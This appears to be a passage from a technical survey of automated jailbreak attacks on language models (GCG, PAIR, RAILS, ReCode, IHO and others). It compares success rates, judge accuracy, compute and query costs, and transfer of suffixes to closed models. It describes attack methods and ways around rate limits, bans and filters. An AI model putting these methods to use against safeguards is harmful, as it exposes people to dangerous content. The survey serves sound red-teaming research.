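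Suppose $p^{+}$ is the better prompt in a pair and $p^{-}$ the worse one. If $\pi$ gives the probability that the attacker writes a prompt and $\pi_0$ the same probability before training, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(p^{+})}{\pi_0(p^{+})}-\log\frac{\pi(p^{-})}{\pi_0(p^{-})}\right]\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the attacker may move from its starting point. Suppose one prompt got the pie recipe and another got a refusal. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the successful prompt and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to 0.22 (with $\beta = 1$). The formula uses nothing from inside the target, so the target can be a whole system with filters around the model.

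The revised edition, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable ... Attacks* (2026), compares IHO with other attacks, including Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Each attack had 512 tries at each of 40 JailbreakBench requests that IHO hadn't trained on. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Target | Best-of-N | PAIR | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO |
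|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 85 | 88 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a filter | 12 | 23 | 55 | 65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 40 | 68 | 80 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 12 | 12 | 17 | 72 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and a filter | 7 | 0 | 10 | 57 |

IHO's lead was small on the undefended models and large on those with circuit breakers. With 40 requests, one success changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the small differences mean little. IHO also had a scoring advantage because it was trained using the same judge that scored the final answers.

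Limbach and colleagues checked the automated judges by having one author label a sample of answers without knowing which attack had produced them. They concluded that automated judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%. IHO's success rates fell after the correction, especially on the model with circuit breakers, but remained higher than those of the attacks they compared it with.

They also tested a commercial reasoning model, GLM-5.3-Flash, through an API with its own content filter. With 128 tries per request, IHO succeeded on 85% of requests and Jailbreak-R1 on 22.5%, before any correction for the judge's errors. GLM-5.3-Flash is a low-cost model, so the result may not apply to the best-defended systems.

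### People

People wrote jailbreaks before automated attacks existed, and many automated attacks still start from their ideas. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 15,140 prompts that contained 1,405 jailbreaks from 131 communities. When a jailbreak fails, people can invent a new kind of disguise for the request, whereas most automated searches only vary the kind they were given.

Human effort also has limits. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes a public test of an Anthropic safeguard that screens conversations, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to break it. In seven days, four of them got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

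### Refusals, rate limits and bans

Attackers who see only a model's text have trouble getting started on a well-defended model, because when every version of a prompt gets the same refusal, they can't tell which came closest. Suppose an assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of starting its reply with the attacker's chosen opening. A hundred tries will almost certainly all end in refusals, even with a new prompt that doubles that chance. An attacker with the weights can see the improvement in a single forward pass, as a drop in loss from 13.8 to 13.1, and can use the gradient to help choose the next change.

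Best-of-N doesn't need this signal, but methods that learn from replies do. AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its next strategy based on the target's last response, did badly on the gpt-oss models. Those models' refusals are nearly all alike, which He and colleagues suggest is one reason. On GLM-5.3-Flash, an IHO attacker trained on the less robust Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better than one trained on GLM itself (92.5% against 85%). Limbach and colleagues think this is because Qwen gave more harmful answers early on, so the attacker had more to learn from.

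Attackers can make up for a weak signal by sending many queries. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that an automated attack had succeeded against two deployed safeguard systems, though its only feedback was whether the system flagged each query. The attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries on one system, and cost $210 and took 800,000 queries on the other. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from banning.

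Ordinary users don't have that exemption. Commercial APIs limit how fast a customer can send queries, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account. Limbach and colleagues had a research grant for this kind of testing, but OpenAI still suspended their account during early experiments, and they decided against attacking Anthropic's models for similar reasons. An attacker can open new accounts or spread the queries out, but this takes more time and effort. None of these limits apply to a downloaded model, so the attacker can run any of these searches for as long as the hardware allows.

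## Which attacks succeed more often for the same budget?

Templates and attacker models usually get harmful answers from an open model with much less computation than GCG. Random search does about as well as GCG when both test the same number of suffixes. These rankings are less certain than they appear from the published percentages, because researchers use different judges, count different things toward the budget, and give the attacks different amounts of help. PAIR, for example, succeeded 4% of the time in one study and nearly 80% in another, on the same model and benchmark.

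### What counts as a success

Early papers on automated jailbreaks often counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators. The rule-based judge from the GCG paper matched the majority vote about 80% of the time, while GPT-4 matched it 88% of the time. The rule-based judge also misclassified 23% of harmless replies as jailbreaks.

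HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two benchmarks from 2024, judge the content of the reply instead. HarmBench's classifier, fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B, checks whether the reply is harmful and relevant to the request. StrongREJECT gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compares six candidate judges with human labels on 200 jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples. It prioritizes few false positives in choosing among them, even though a cautious judge may lower every attack's success rate.

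Judges that read the content still give different results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests them on 596 replies with human labels. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged too many replies. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 40 of 100 replies were harmful, the measured success rate would be 47% with HarmBench's classifier and between 3% and about 30% with the chat models.

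*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on replies produced by attacks, which can look quite different from those developers use to check a judge. The researchers attacked four open models with GCG, its REINFORCE version, PAIR and Best-of-N, and also sent the requests unchanged. They collected 6,642 human labels and found that the published judges they tested did only slightly better than chance on average.

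That result applies to difficult cases. The researchers labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already rated as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But the flagged replies are the ones that make up a success rate. According to the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so fewer than a quarter of this judge's successes were real. (The paper attaches the percentages the other way round, but it also says that the lowest harm scores were the most common, which fits the counts.)

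Attacks that make many tries gain the most from a lenient judge. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that gets 100 harmless replies to every request will show a success rate of about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Best-of-N benefits disproportionately from such mistakes. As a rough correction, the paper multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, so a rate of 80% with a precision of 0.5 becomes 40%. This doesn't add back the harmful replies that the judge missed.

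Even a correctly flagged answer may be of little use to an attacker. The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail or its code would not run. The same paper cites earlier work in which a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks were invented or practically useless, and a study in which models gave deceptive answers that only sounded harmful but fooled the classifiers.

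An answer that counts as a successful jailbreak under one rubric can score low under another. He and colleagues had GPT-4o score attacks on the 100 JailbreakBench requests under two rubrics. Under the first, which counts only the top score as a success, code-completion templates succeeded on 11 requests against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under StrongREJECT's rubric, which runs from 0 to 1, the average score over all 100 requests was 0.014, so those 11 answers can't have averaged more than about 0.13. Against GPT-5, the same templates succeeded on 33 requests and averaged 0.207 over all 100, so the successful answers could have averaged up to 0.63. Even a high StrongREJECT score doesn't show that the instructions would work, since it depends on how specific and convincing the answer is.

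### Random search and GCG with equal tests

The most direct way to measure what the gradient adds is to compare GCG with a random search that tests the same number of suffixes. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) makes this comparison using RAILS, a random search that uses no handwritten template or attacker model. In each round, RAILS makes about a thousand copies of the current suffix with random token swaps, computes the loss of each copy and continues from the best one. GCG works the same way, except that it draws its swaps from a shortlist made using the gradient.

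The table shows success rates on Llama-2-7B with a 20-token suffix and 250,000 evaluations, about as many as a GCG search uses with the 2023 settings.

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45 ± 5 |
| Bare random search | 42 ± 4 |
| RAILS without its new loss | 77 ± 1 |
| RAILS with one final prompt | 78 ± 3 |
| Full RAILS | 80 ± 2 |

The difference between GCG and the bare random search is smaller than the margins of error, so using the gradient to shortlist swaps added little or nothing here, though a modest benefit is still possible. In the REINFORCE experiments on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues found that gradient-guided swaps did better than random ones when both used the same rule to choose among candidates.

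RAILS adds two things to the bare search. The first is a stricter loss. The ordinary token-forcing loss can fall because the later words of the chosen opening become more likely, even while the model would still start with a different word. For the $k$-th token of the opening, RAILS uses

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if any earlier token is not the model's top choice,}\\ -\log p(y^{*}_k \mid x, y^{*}_{<k}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

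If the cooking assistant ranks "I" above "Sure" as its first token, the stricter loss assigns a penalty of 100 to every token after "Sure". The search can remove that penalty only by making "Sure" the top choice, so it tends to match the target opening from left to right. RAILS gives this loss a weight of 0.9 and the ordinary loss a weight of 0.1. Judging by the table, the stricter loss raises the success rate by only a few percentage points.

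The second addition, which accounts for most of the improvement, improves how RAILS chooses its final suffixes. RAILS saves every suffix it tests. At the end, it takes the 50 with the lowest loss and the best suffix from each of 50 randomly chosen rounds. It runs the model on all 100, has a judge read the replies and keeps up to 20 suffixes that worked. Suffixes with the lowest loss are often nearly identical, so they tend to fail together. Taking half of the 100 candidates from different rounds raised the success rate at this stage from about 78% to 86%. A suffix with a slightly higher loss can work better because the loss measures only the opening of the reply.

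GCG could use the same selection, since it also tests hundreds of thousands of suffixes and normally discards nearly all of them. Nurlanov and colleagues ran GCG without it, so the gap between 80% and 45% doesn't measure the effect of replacing gradients with random search. The selection also gives RAILS 100 extra attempts on the target model. The version with one final prompt benefits too, because that prompt has already worked once.

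RAILS still needs output probabilities for an opening that the attacker supplies. Like BEAST, it therefore runs in practice on downloaded models, where gradients are also available. One advantage of random search there is that it can attack models with different vocabularies together. It adds up their losses instead of their gradients, so each model can split the same text into its own tokens.

Nurlanov and colleagues used this to look for suffixes that transfer to closed models. The table shows success rates in percent, with up to 20 suffixes per request for RAILS.

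| Attack and source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS: Llama-2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| RAILS: Llama-2, Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| RAILS: Llama-2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| RAILS: Llama-3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| GCG | 53.5 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

The paper's main comparison takes the best RAILS figure for each target (82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%), but no single group of source models achieved all three. The group that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini did worse than GCG on GPT-4. All the RAILS percentages are multiples of 1/41, so the researchers probably used 41 requests, which would make the difference between 12.2% and 22.0% only four requests.

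Nurlanov and colleagues attribute the transfer to mixing vocabularies. Adding Qwen, whose vocabulary differs from the one Llama-2 and Vicuna share, helped on two of the three targets. But they didn't test adding a third model with the Llama-2 vocabulary, which might have helped too. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. The closed models in this test date from 2023 and 2024.

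### Counting all the computation

The number of tests is a poor measure of cost when one attack also runs an attacker model and another computes gradients. In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed limiting attackers by computation, because people don't check the inputs to a language model and there is little value in making an attack invisible. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured this cost in FLOPs for three attacks: GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates. Their formulas for one step of each attack are

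$$\begin{aligned}
c_{\text{template}} &= 2NL_{\text{reply}} + 2N_JL_J,\\
c_{\text{PAIR}} &= c_{\text{template}} + 2N_AL_A,\\
c_{\text{GCG}} &= c_{\text{template}} + (128+3)\cdot 2NL_{\text{opt}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $N$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of weights in the target, judge and attacker models, and each $L$ is a number of tokens. GCG tests 128 candidates per step, and the formula counts the gradient as three more forward passes.

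Each attack had at most ten steps per request and stopped at its first success. The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs), by the time the attack had succeeded on half of the 200 HarmBench requests. The last three columns give success rates in percent after ten steps. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of its training.

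| Target | GCG, TFLOPs | PAIR, TFLOPs | Templates, TFLOPs | GCG, % | PAIR, % | Templates, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73 | 97 | 94 |
| Tulu 3 8B, early stage | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final stage | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 | 36 | 98 | 86 |
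| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 67 | 75 | 83 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 10 times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates.

These figures are lower than the formulas imply. The paper gives the judge's input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, so a judge with 8 billion weights would need about 30 TFLOPs per verdict, which is more than the total for templates on Qwen2.5-7B. The totals do seem to include the judge, though, because ten replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B take at most about 3 TFLOPs and the table lists 8.2 for templates on that model. The figures would be consistent with the formulas if each verdict used no more than about 500 tokens.

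At 500 tokens per judge verdict, one step on Qwen2.5-7B takes about 12 TFLOPs with templates and 195 with GCG. Both attacks reached 50% success after about two steps, so the gap in total compute comes almost entirely from the compute per step. The judge accounts for most of the templates' compute. An attacker who read the replies himself would avoid that compute, and GCG would then need roughly 50 times as much as templates.

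After two steps, GCG has replaced at most two of the 20 exclamation marks it starts with. Its early successes are therefore probably due more to Qwen2.5-7B's weak refusals, or to a lenient judge, than to the search. Ten steps test only 1,280 candidates, compared with 256,000 in the 2023 experiments. Panfilov and colleagues' comparison of optimisers allowed about 250 times as much computation per target as GCG used here to reach 50% success.

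One of the paper's examples shows how the judge could favour PAIR. The attacker model started with a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, it had changed this into a request for a guide to sharing open-source software. The judge saw only the rewritten request and counted the harmless answer as a success. GCG can't benefit this way because it leaves the original request in the prompt.

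Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG. From the 0.5B to the 7B version of Qwen2.5, the computation used rose 20-fold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for templates. But a GCG step takes about 15 times as much computation on the larger model whether or not it is harder to attack. The templates' computation rose less because most of it goes to running the judge, which stayed the same size. The success rates are better evidence, and they fell from 99% to 73% for GCG and from 99% to 94% for templates. This suggests that a larger model is also better protected against GCG than against templates, but by a smaller margin than the computation figures imply.

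Safety training also changed how the attacks compared. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, which lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG finds strings outside that range. This might explain why the training protected less against GCG than against PAIR, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to GCG.

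### GCG with a longer search

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran GCG with HarmBench's standard settings, and it did better than PAIR on nine of ten open models. They also tested whether the attacks could produce text that looks less like gibberish. For this they counted how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and computed the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens:

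$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8) = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt passes if its perplexity stays below 38,276 throughout, a limit that 99.9% of natural text meets. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of following the previous one, the perplexity would be 1,000 and the prompt would pass, but it would fail if the chance were 1 in 100,000.

The researchers adapted each attack to stay within the limit. For example, they restricted GCG to token swaps that met it. The table gives average success rates, in percent, across the ten models.

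| Attack | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with a handwritten template | 89 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 10 |

Random search also needed the least computation. It used the template that Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote, while GCG had only its suffix, which may explain why random search led by so much here when Nurlanov and colleagues found a tie. On Llama-2-7B, random search with the template reached 82% and GCG reached 36%. The template alone had never succeeded against that model in the earlier tests, so the 82% came from combining it with search. GCG might do equally well with the same template.

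The results for PAIR are harder to reconcile. Using HarmBench requests on Llama-3.1-8B, Boreiko and colleagues measured a success rate of 4%, and He and colleagues later measured 79.5%. The first study put a safety instruction in front of every conversation. The second used a different attacker model and judge, and allowed 100 queries per request. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and we can't tell from these studies which mattered most.

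### The price of a full search

A full GCG search with the 2023 settings takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on a model with 7 billion weights, 900 times the figure Ehghaghi and colleagues give for Qwen2.5-7B. With the computation used in the full search, the model could write about 100,000 replies of 250 tokens each. PAIR typically needs fewer than 100 replies, and even the largest Best-of-N runs used 10,000.

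A processor that sustained 100 trillion FLOPs per second would finish the search in an hour, but real software can be much slower. Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs took up to ten hours for 200 requests on one Nvidia L40S, a data-centre graphics processor. If every request had used all ten steps, the processor would have sustained about 11 trillion FLOPs per second. At that speed, the search would take about nine hours. Assuming a rent of $2 per hour, the search would cost $2 at the faster speed and about $18 at the slower one.

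Queries can be very cheap by comparison. Davies and colleagues' attacks on two safeguard systems cost 0.03 to 0.05 cents per query, so $2 buys 4,000 to 7,600 queries. However, these systems only had to flag a message, and a long answer from a leading model costs more.

GCG takes less computation per request when one suffix works on many requests. A joint search over 25 requests takes up to 25 times as much computation as a search for one, or $50 to $450 at the same rental price, but the attacker can then reuse the suffix without searching again. Even spread over 1,000 new requests, the search takes as much computation per request as generating about 2,600 replies. Templates are just as reusable and don't require a search.

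### The same number of queries

An attacker targeting a commercial model may care more about queries than computation, because the provider can limit queries or close the account. In August 2026, He and colleagues therefore compared black-box attacks by the number of replies they requested from the target. The table shows success rates in percent on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, averaged over five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, the two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o.

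| Queries per request | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 92.4 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| 50 | 98.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 47.8 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 |

ReNeLLM led at every budget, but the order of the other attacks changed a lot as the budget grew. PAIR was third of the eight attacks in the full ranking at five queries and sixth at 100, while Best-of-N caught up with TAP at 30 queries and then passed it. A paper that tested PAIR with five queries and Best-of-N with 100 would greatly exaggerate the difference between them. Eight fixed code-completion templates reached a 91.2% success rate with at most eight queries, which was higher than any other attack except ReNeLLM reached with 100.

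He and colleagues tested how much these results depend on the choice of requests by drawing 2,000 random samples of the requests, with repeats allowed. The broad patterns held on both models they checked, but small differences at a single budget were often within the uncertainty.

Counting only queries to the target leaves out calls to the attacker model. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one query per request but called its attacker model 17.5 times on average. PAIR needed 13 queries and 7.1 attacker calls to reach the same rate. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed 4 queries and 30 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming, which builds up a varied archive of prompts, needed 82 queries and 20 attacker calls. An attacker who has a fast local model and whose account is closely monitored would prefer ReNeLLM.

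The same researchers designed ReCode to reduce both. For each query, an attacker model rewrites the request once to make it sound less harmful. ReCode then adds random spelling changes and places the result in a code template. The researchers tested ReCode on three closed models released between August 2025 and February 2026. The table gives success rates in percent with 20 queries per request, or eight for the fixed templates.

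| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-completion templates | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Best-of-N | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| TAP | 50 | 12 | 43 |
| ReNeLLM | 31 | 54 | 21 |
| ReCode | 85 | 80 | 46 |

The fixed templates did much worse on these models than on the older ones. A stricter judge explains little of this drop. On the two gpt-oss models, switching the judge from Llama Guard 4 to GPT-4o lowered the templates' success rates only from 89% to 86% on one and from 82% to 76% on the other. Without the rewriting, ReCode succeeded on at most 12% of requests against any of the three closed models.

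On Claude, leaving out the code template raised the success rate from 46% to 57%, and the share of queries that the provider's filter blocked fell from 40.4% to 15.1%.

He and colleagues didn't include any gradient attacks. An attacker can search for a suffix on a downloaded model without querying the closed model, then try the suffix on the closed model with a single query. GCG can therefore use the most computation of any attack but among the fewest queries, provided that its suffixes transfer.

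## Do suffixes found on an open model work on a closed one?

Suffixes found on open models sometimes work on closed ones, but success rates vary widely. In 2023 they ranged from 87% on GPT-3.5 to 2% on Claude 2, and later researchers mostly got low rates on well-trained models.

The more reliably suffixes transfer from open models to closed ones, the less protection a developer gains by keeping a model's gradients private, because an attacker can use an open model's gradients instead.

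### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues ran GCG twice on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, using 25 requests, and got one suffix from each run. For a third suffix, they added the 7B and 13B versions of Guanaco to the search. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
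|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

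These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place, and "up to 84%" for the two models in another.

The last row allows up to four tries per request. On Google's PaLM 2, each try also produced eight replies, and one harmful reply counted as a success, so the 66% may reflect up to 32 replies per request. Claude 2's 2.1% is eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspect that a content filter in Claude's chat interface stopped some of the other requests before they reached the model.

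The suffixes worked much better when a person reworded the requests. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The team warned the companies before publishing and expected its examples to stop working, so a later failure on the same product could be due to a patch.

### When the search runs too long

In the search on four open models, transfer to closed models improved over roughly the first half of the 500 steps, then got worse, although the loss on the open models was still falling slowly. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Once a suffix makes the open models comply, the search can probably lower the loss further only by exploiting quirks that other models don't share.

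They still chose the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, so a shorter search might have done better than the table shows. An attacker can't tell when transfer peaks without querying the closed model. Testing the suffixes on another open model left out of the search might give a rough idea of when to stop.

### Was Vicuna a special case?

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues guessed that Vicuna's training explained the suffixes' high success rate on GPT-3.5, and proposed testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one of their comparisons, suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred best. But that result is an average over several closed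 models, so it doesn't show that copying Claude helps against Claude.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea on open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They trained a "student" model for one pass on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The three teacher-student pairs were Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.2-3B, and Gemma-2-27B with Qwen2.5-14B.

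They then used GCG to find suffixes on each student before and after this training. In all three pairs, the suffixes found afterwards worked better on the teacher. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests, so an attacker could copy a closed model this way without sending it anything suspicious.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports a less encouraging result for attackers. The researchers trained the version of Llama-2-7B without chat training to imitate the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the copy started from the same weights as the original. GCG broke the copy easily. But when they tried suffixes from 21 single models and groups of models, including this copy, almost none worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat except those optimised on it directly.

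The two results are compatible. Angell and colleagues show that copying raises transfer, while Meade and colleagues show that transfer can still be very low even with a close copy. GPT-3.5 was probably an easy target as well as a related one.

### Failures on better-trained models

Meade and colleagues tested whether the 2023 suffixes were as universal as people had come to believe. They reran GCG on three groups of source models from the original study, produced three suffixes per group, and tested them on 13 open models, using Llama Guard to judge the replies. They counted only the increase over the success rate without a suffix, so a model that already answered harmful requests didn't inflate the result.

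The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or another model rated higher. Some models trained only on example answers, such as Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, were vulnerable to the same suffixes. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat in either direction.

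That last failure was partly due to the search. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three runs produced no useful suffix in 24 hours. A suffix that fails on its source model has little chance elsewhere. This doesn't explain why the Vicuna suffixes failed on the preference-trained models, because some of those suffixes did work on Guanaco and MPT.

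Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on these closed-model results because outsiders can't tell which filters or patches a company has added.

### Loosening the target

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that the token-forcing loss is partly why suffixes transfer poorly. An attacker who has the weights of model A but not model B wants a prompt that jailbreaks both. But the loss steers the search towards prompts that jailbreak A by making it start its reply with one exact text, and few of those prompts may also jailbreak B.

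They identify two needless constraints. The first is the fixed opening. If the cooking assistant would naturally begin "To make an apple pie", the search has to find tokens that make it comply with the request and also change its opening to "Sure, here is a recipe". The second is the need to match the later tokens of the opening, where models differ in formatting. For example, Llama 3 tends to print "Step 1" in bold after a blank line, while Llama 2 tends to use plain text.

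Their attack states the desired opening in the prompt as an instruction, so that starting with it becomes natural for the model. It also computes the loss on only the first $s$ tokens of the opening:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{s}\log p(y^{*}_i \mid x, y^{*}_{<i}).$$

In the earlier example of a three-token opening whose first token had a probability of 0.5, setting $s = 1$ cuts the loss from 4.6 to 0.69. The search then gains nothing by adjusting the last two tokens.

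Yang and colleagues optimised strings of 100 tokens on 20 requests and tested them on 200 HarmBench requests. They used either Llama-3-8B or Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source model and compared their attack with a slightly improved GCG. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. Figures in brackets are for the source model.

| Target | GCG on Llama-3 | Looser target, Llama-3 | GCG on Llama-2 | Looser target, Llama-2 |
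|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | (31.5) | (85.2) | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2 | 21.0 | (50.8) | (77.8) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 | 87.5 | 25.3 | 81.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 | 58.8 | 32.3 | 67.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 | 88.2 | 18.7 | 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 | 72.2 | 57.3 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Average without the source | 18.4 | 50.3 | 20.5 | 49.9 |

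The average success rate rose a lot, but most of the gain came from targets with weak defences. The attack still failed on more than 80% of requests to a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

The instruction accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With Llama-3 as the source, adding the instruction alone raised the average from 18.4% to 44.8%, while shortening the loss alone lowered it to 14.1%. This is good evidence that forcing an unnatural opening hurts transfer, but there is much less evidence that the later tokens hurt it.

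The instruction is also ordinary text that any chat model can follow, so some of the extra transfer may have nothing to do with gradients. In the 2023 test, just telling an earlier GPT-4 to start with "Sure, here's" worked on 13.1% of requests, about the same as the 13.5% here, although the requests and the model version differed. The same instruction worked on only 5.7% of requests on GPT-3.5, so the optimised tokens probably did matter there.

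### What predicts transfer

Similar internal representations are one predictor. Angell and colleagues measured similarity by giving two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and finding, for each prompt, the 100 others whose activations were closest. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in the two models, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

Suppose each model lists three neighbours for a question about apple pie, and two appear in both lists. Together the lists contain four different prompts, so the similarity for this question is 2/4, or 0.5.

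One study tested 10,329 fixed jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but it was sometimes good for dissimilar ones. The prompts came from 33 general strategies, so the result may not apply fully to suffixes optimized on one model with GCG.

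A prompt's strength here means its average harmfulness score over ten replies from the source model. A suffix from a GCG search that runs too long can have a very low loss without being a strong jailbreak by this measure.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the models. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They also computed each model's refusal direction $v$, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. If $a$ is the activation vector for a request alone and $a_s$ the vector for the request with suffix $s$, the suffix's "push" is

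$$\Delta = a\cdot v - a_s\cdot v.$$

If the first product is 8 and the second is 3, the suffix has pushed the model 5 units away from refusing. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that were initially less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions mattered less, though how much less depended on the model. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred from one to the other.

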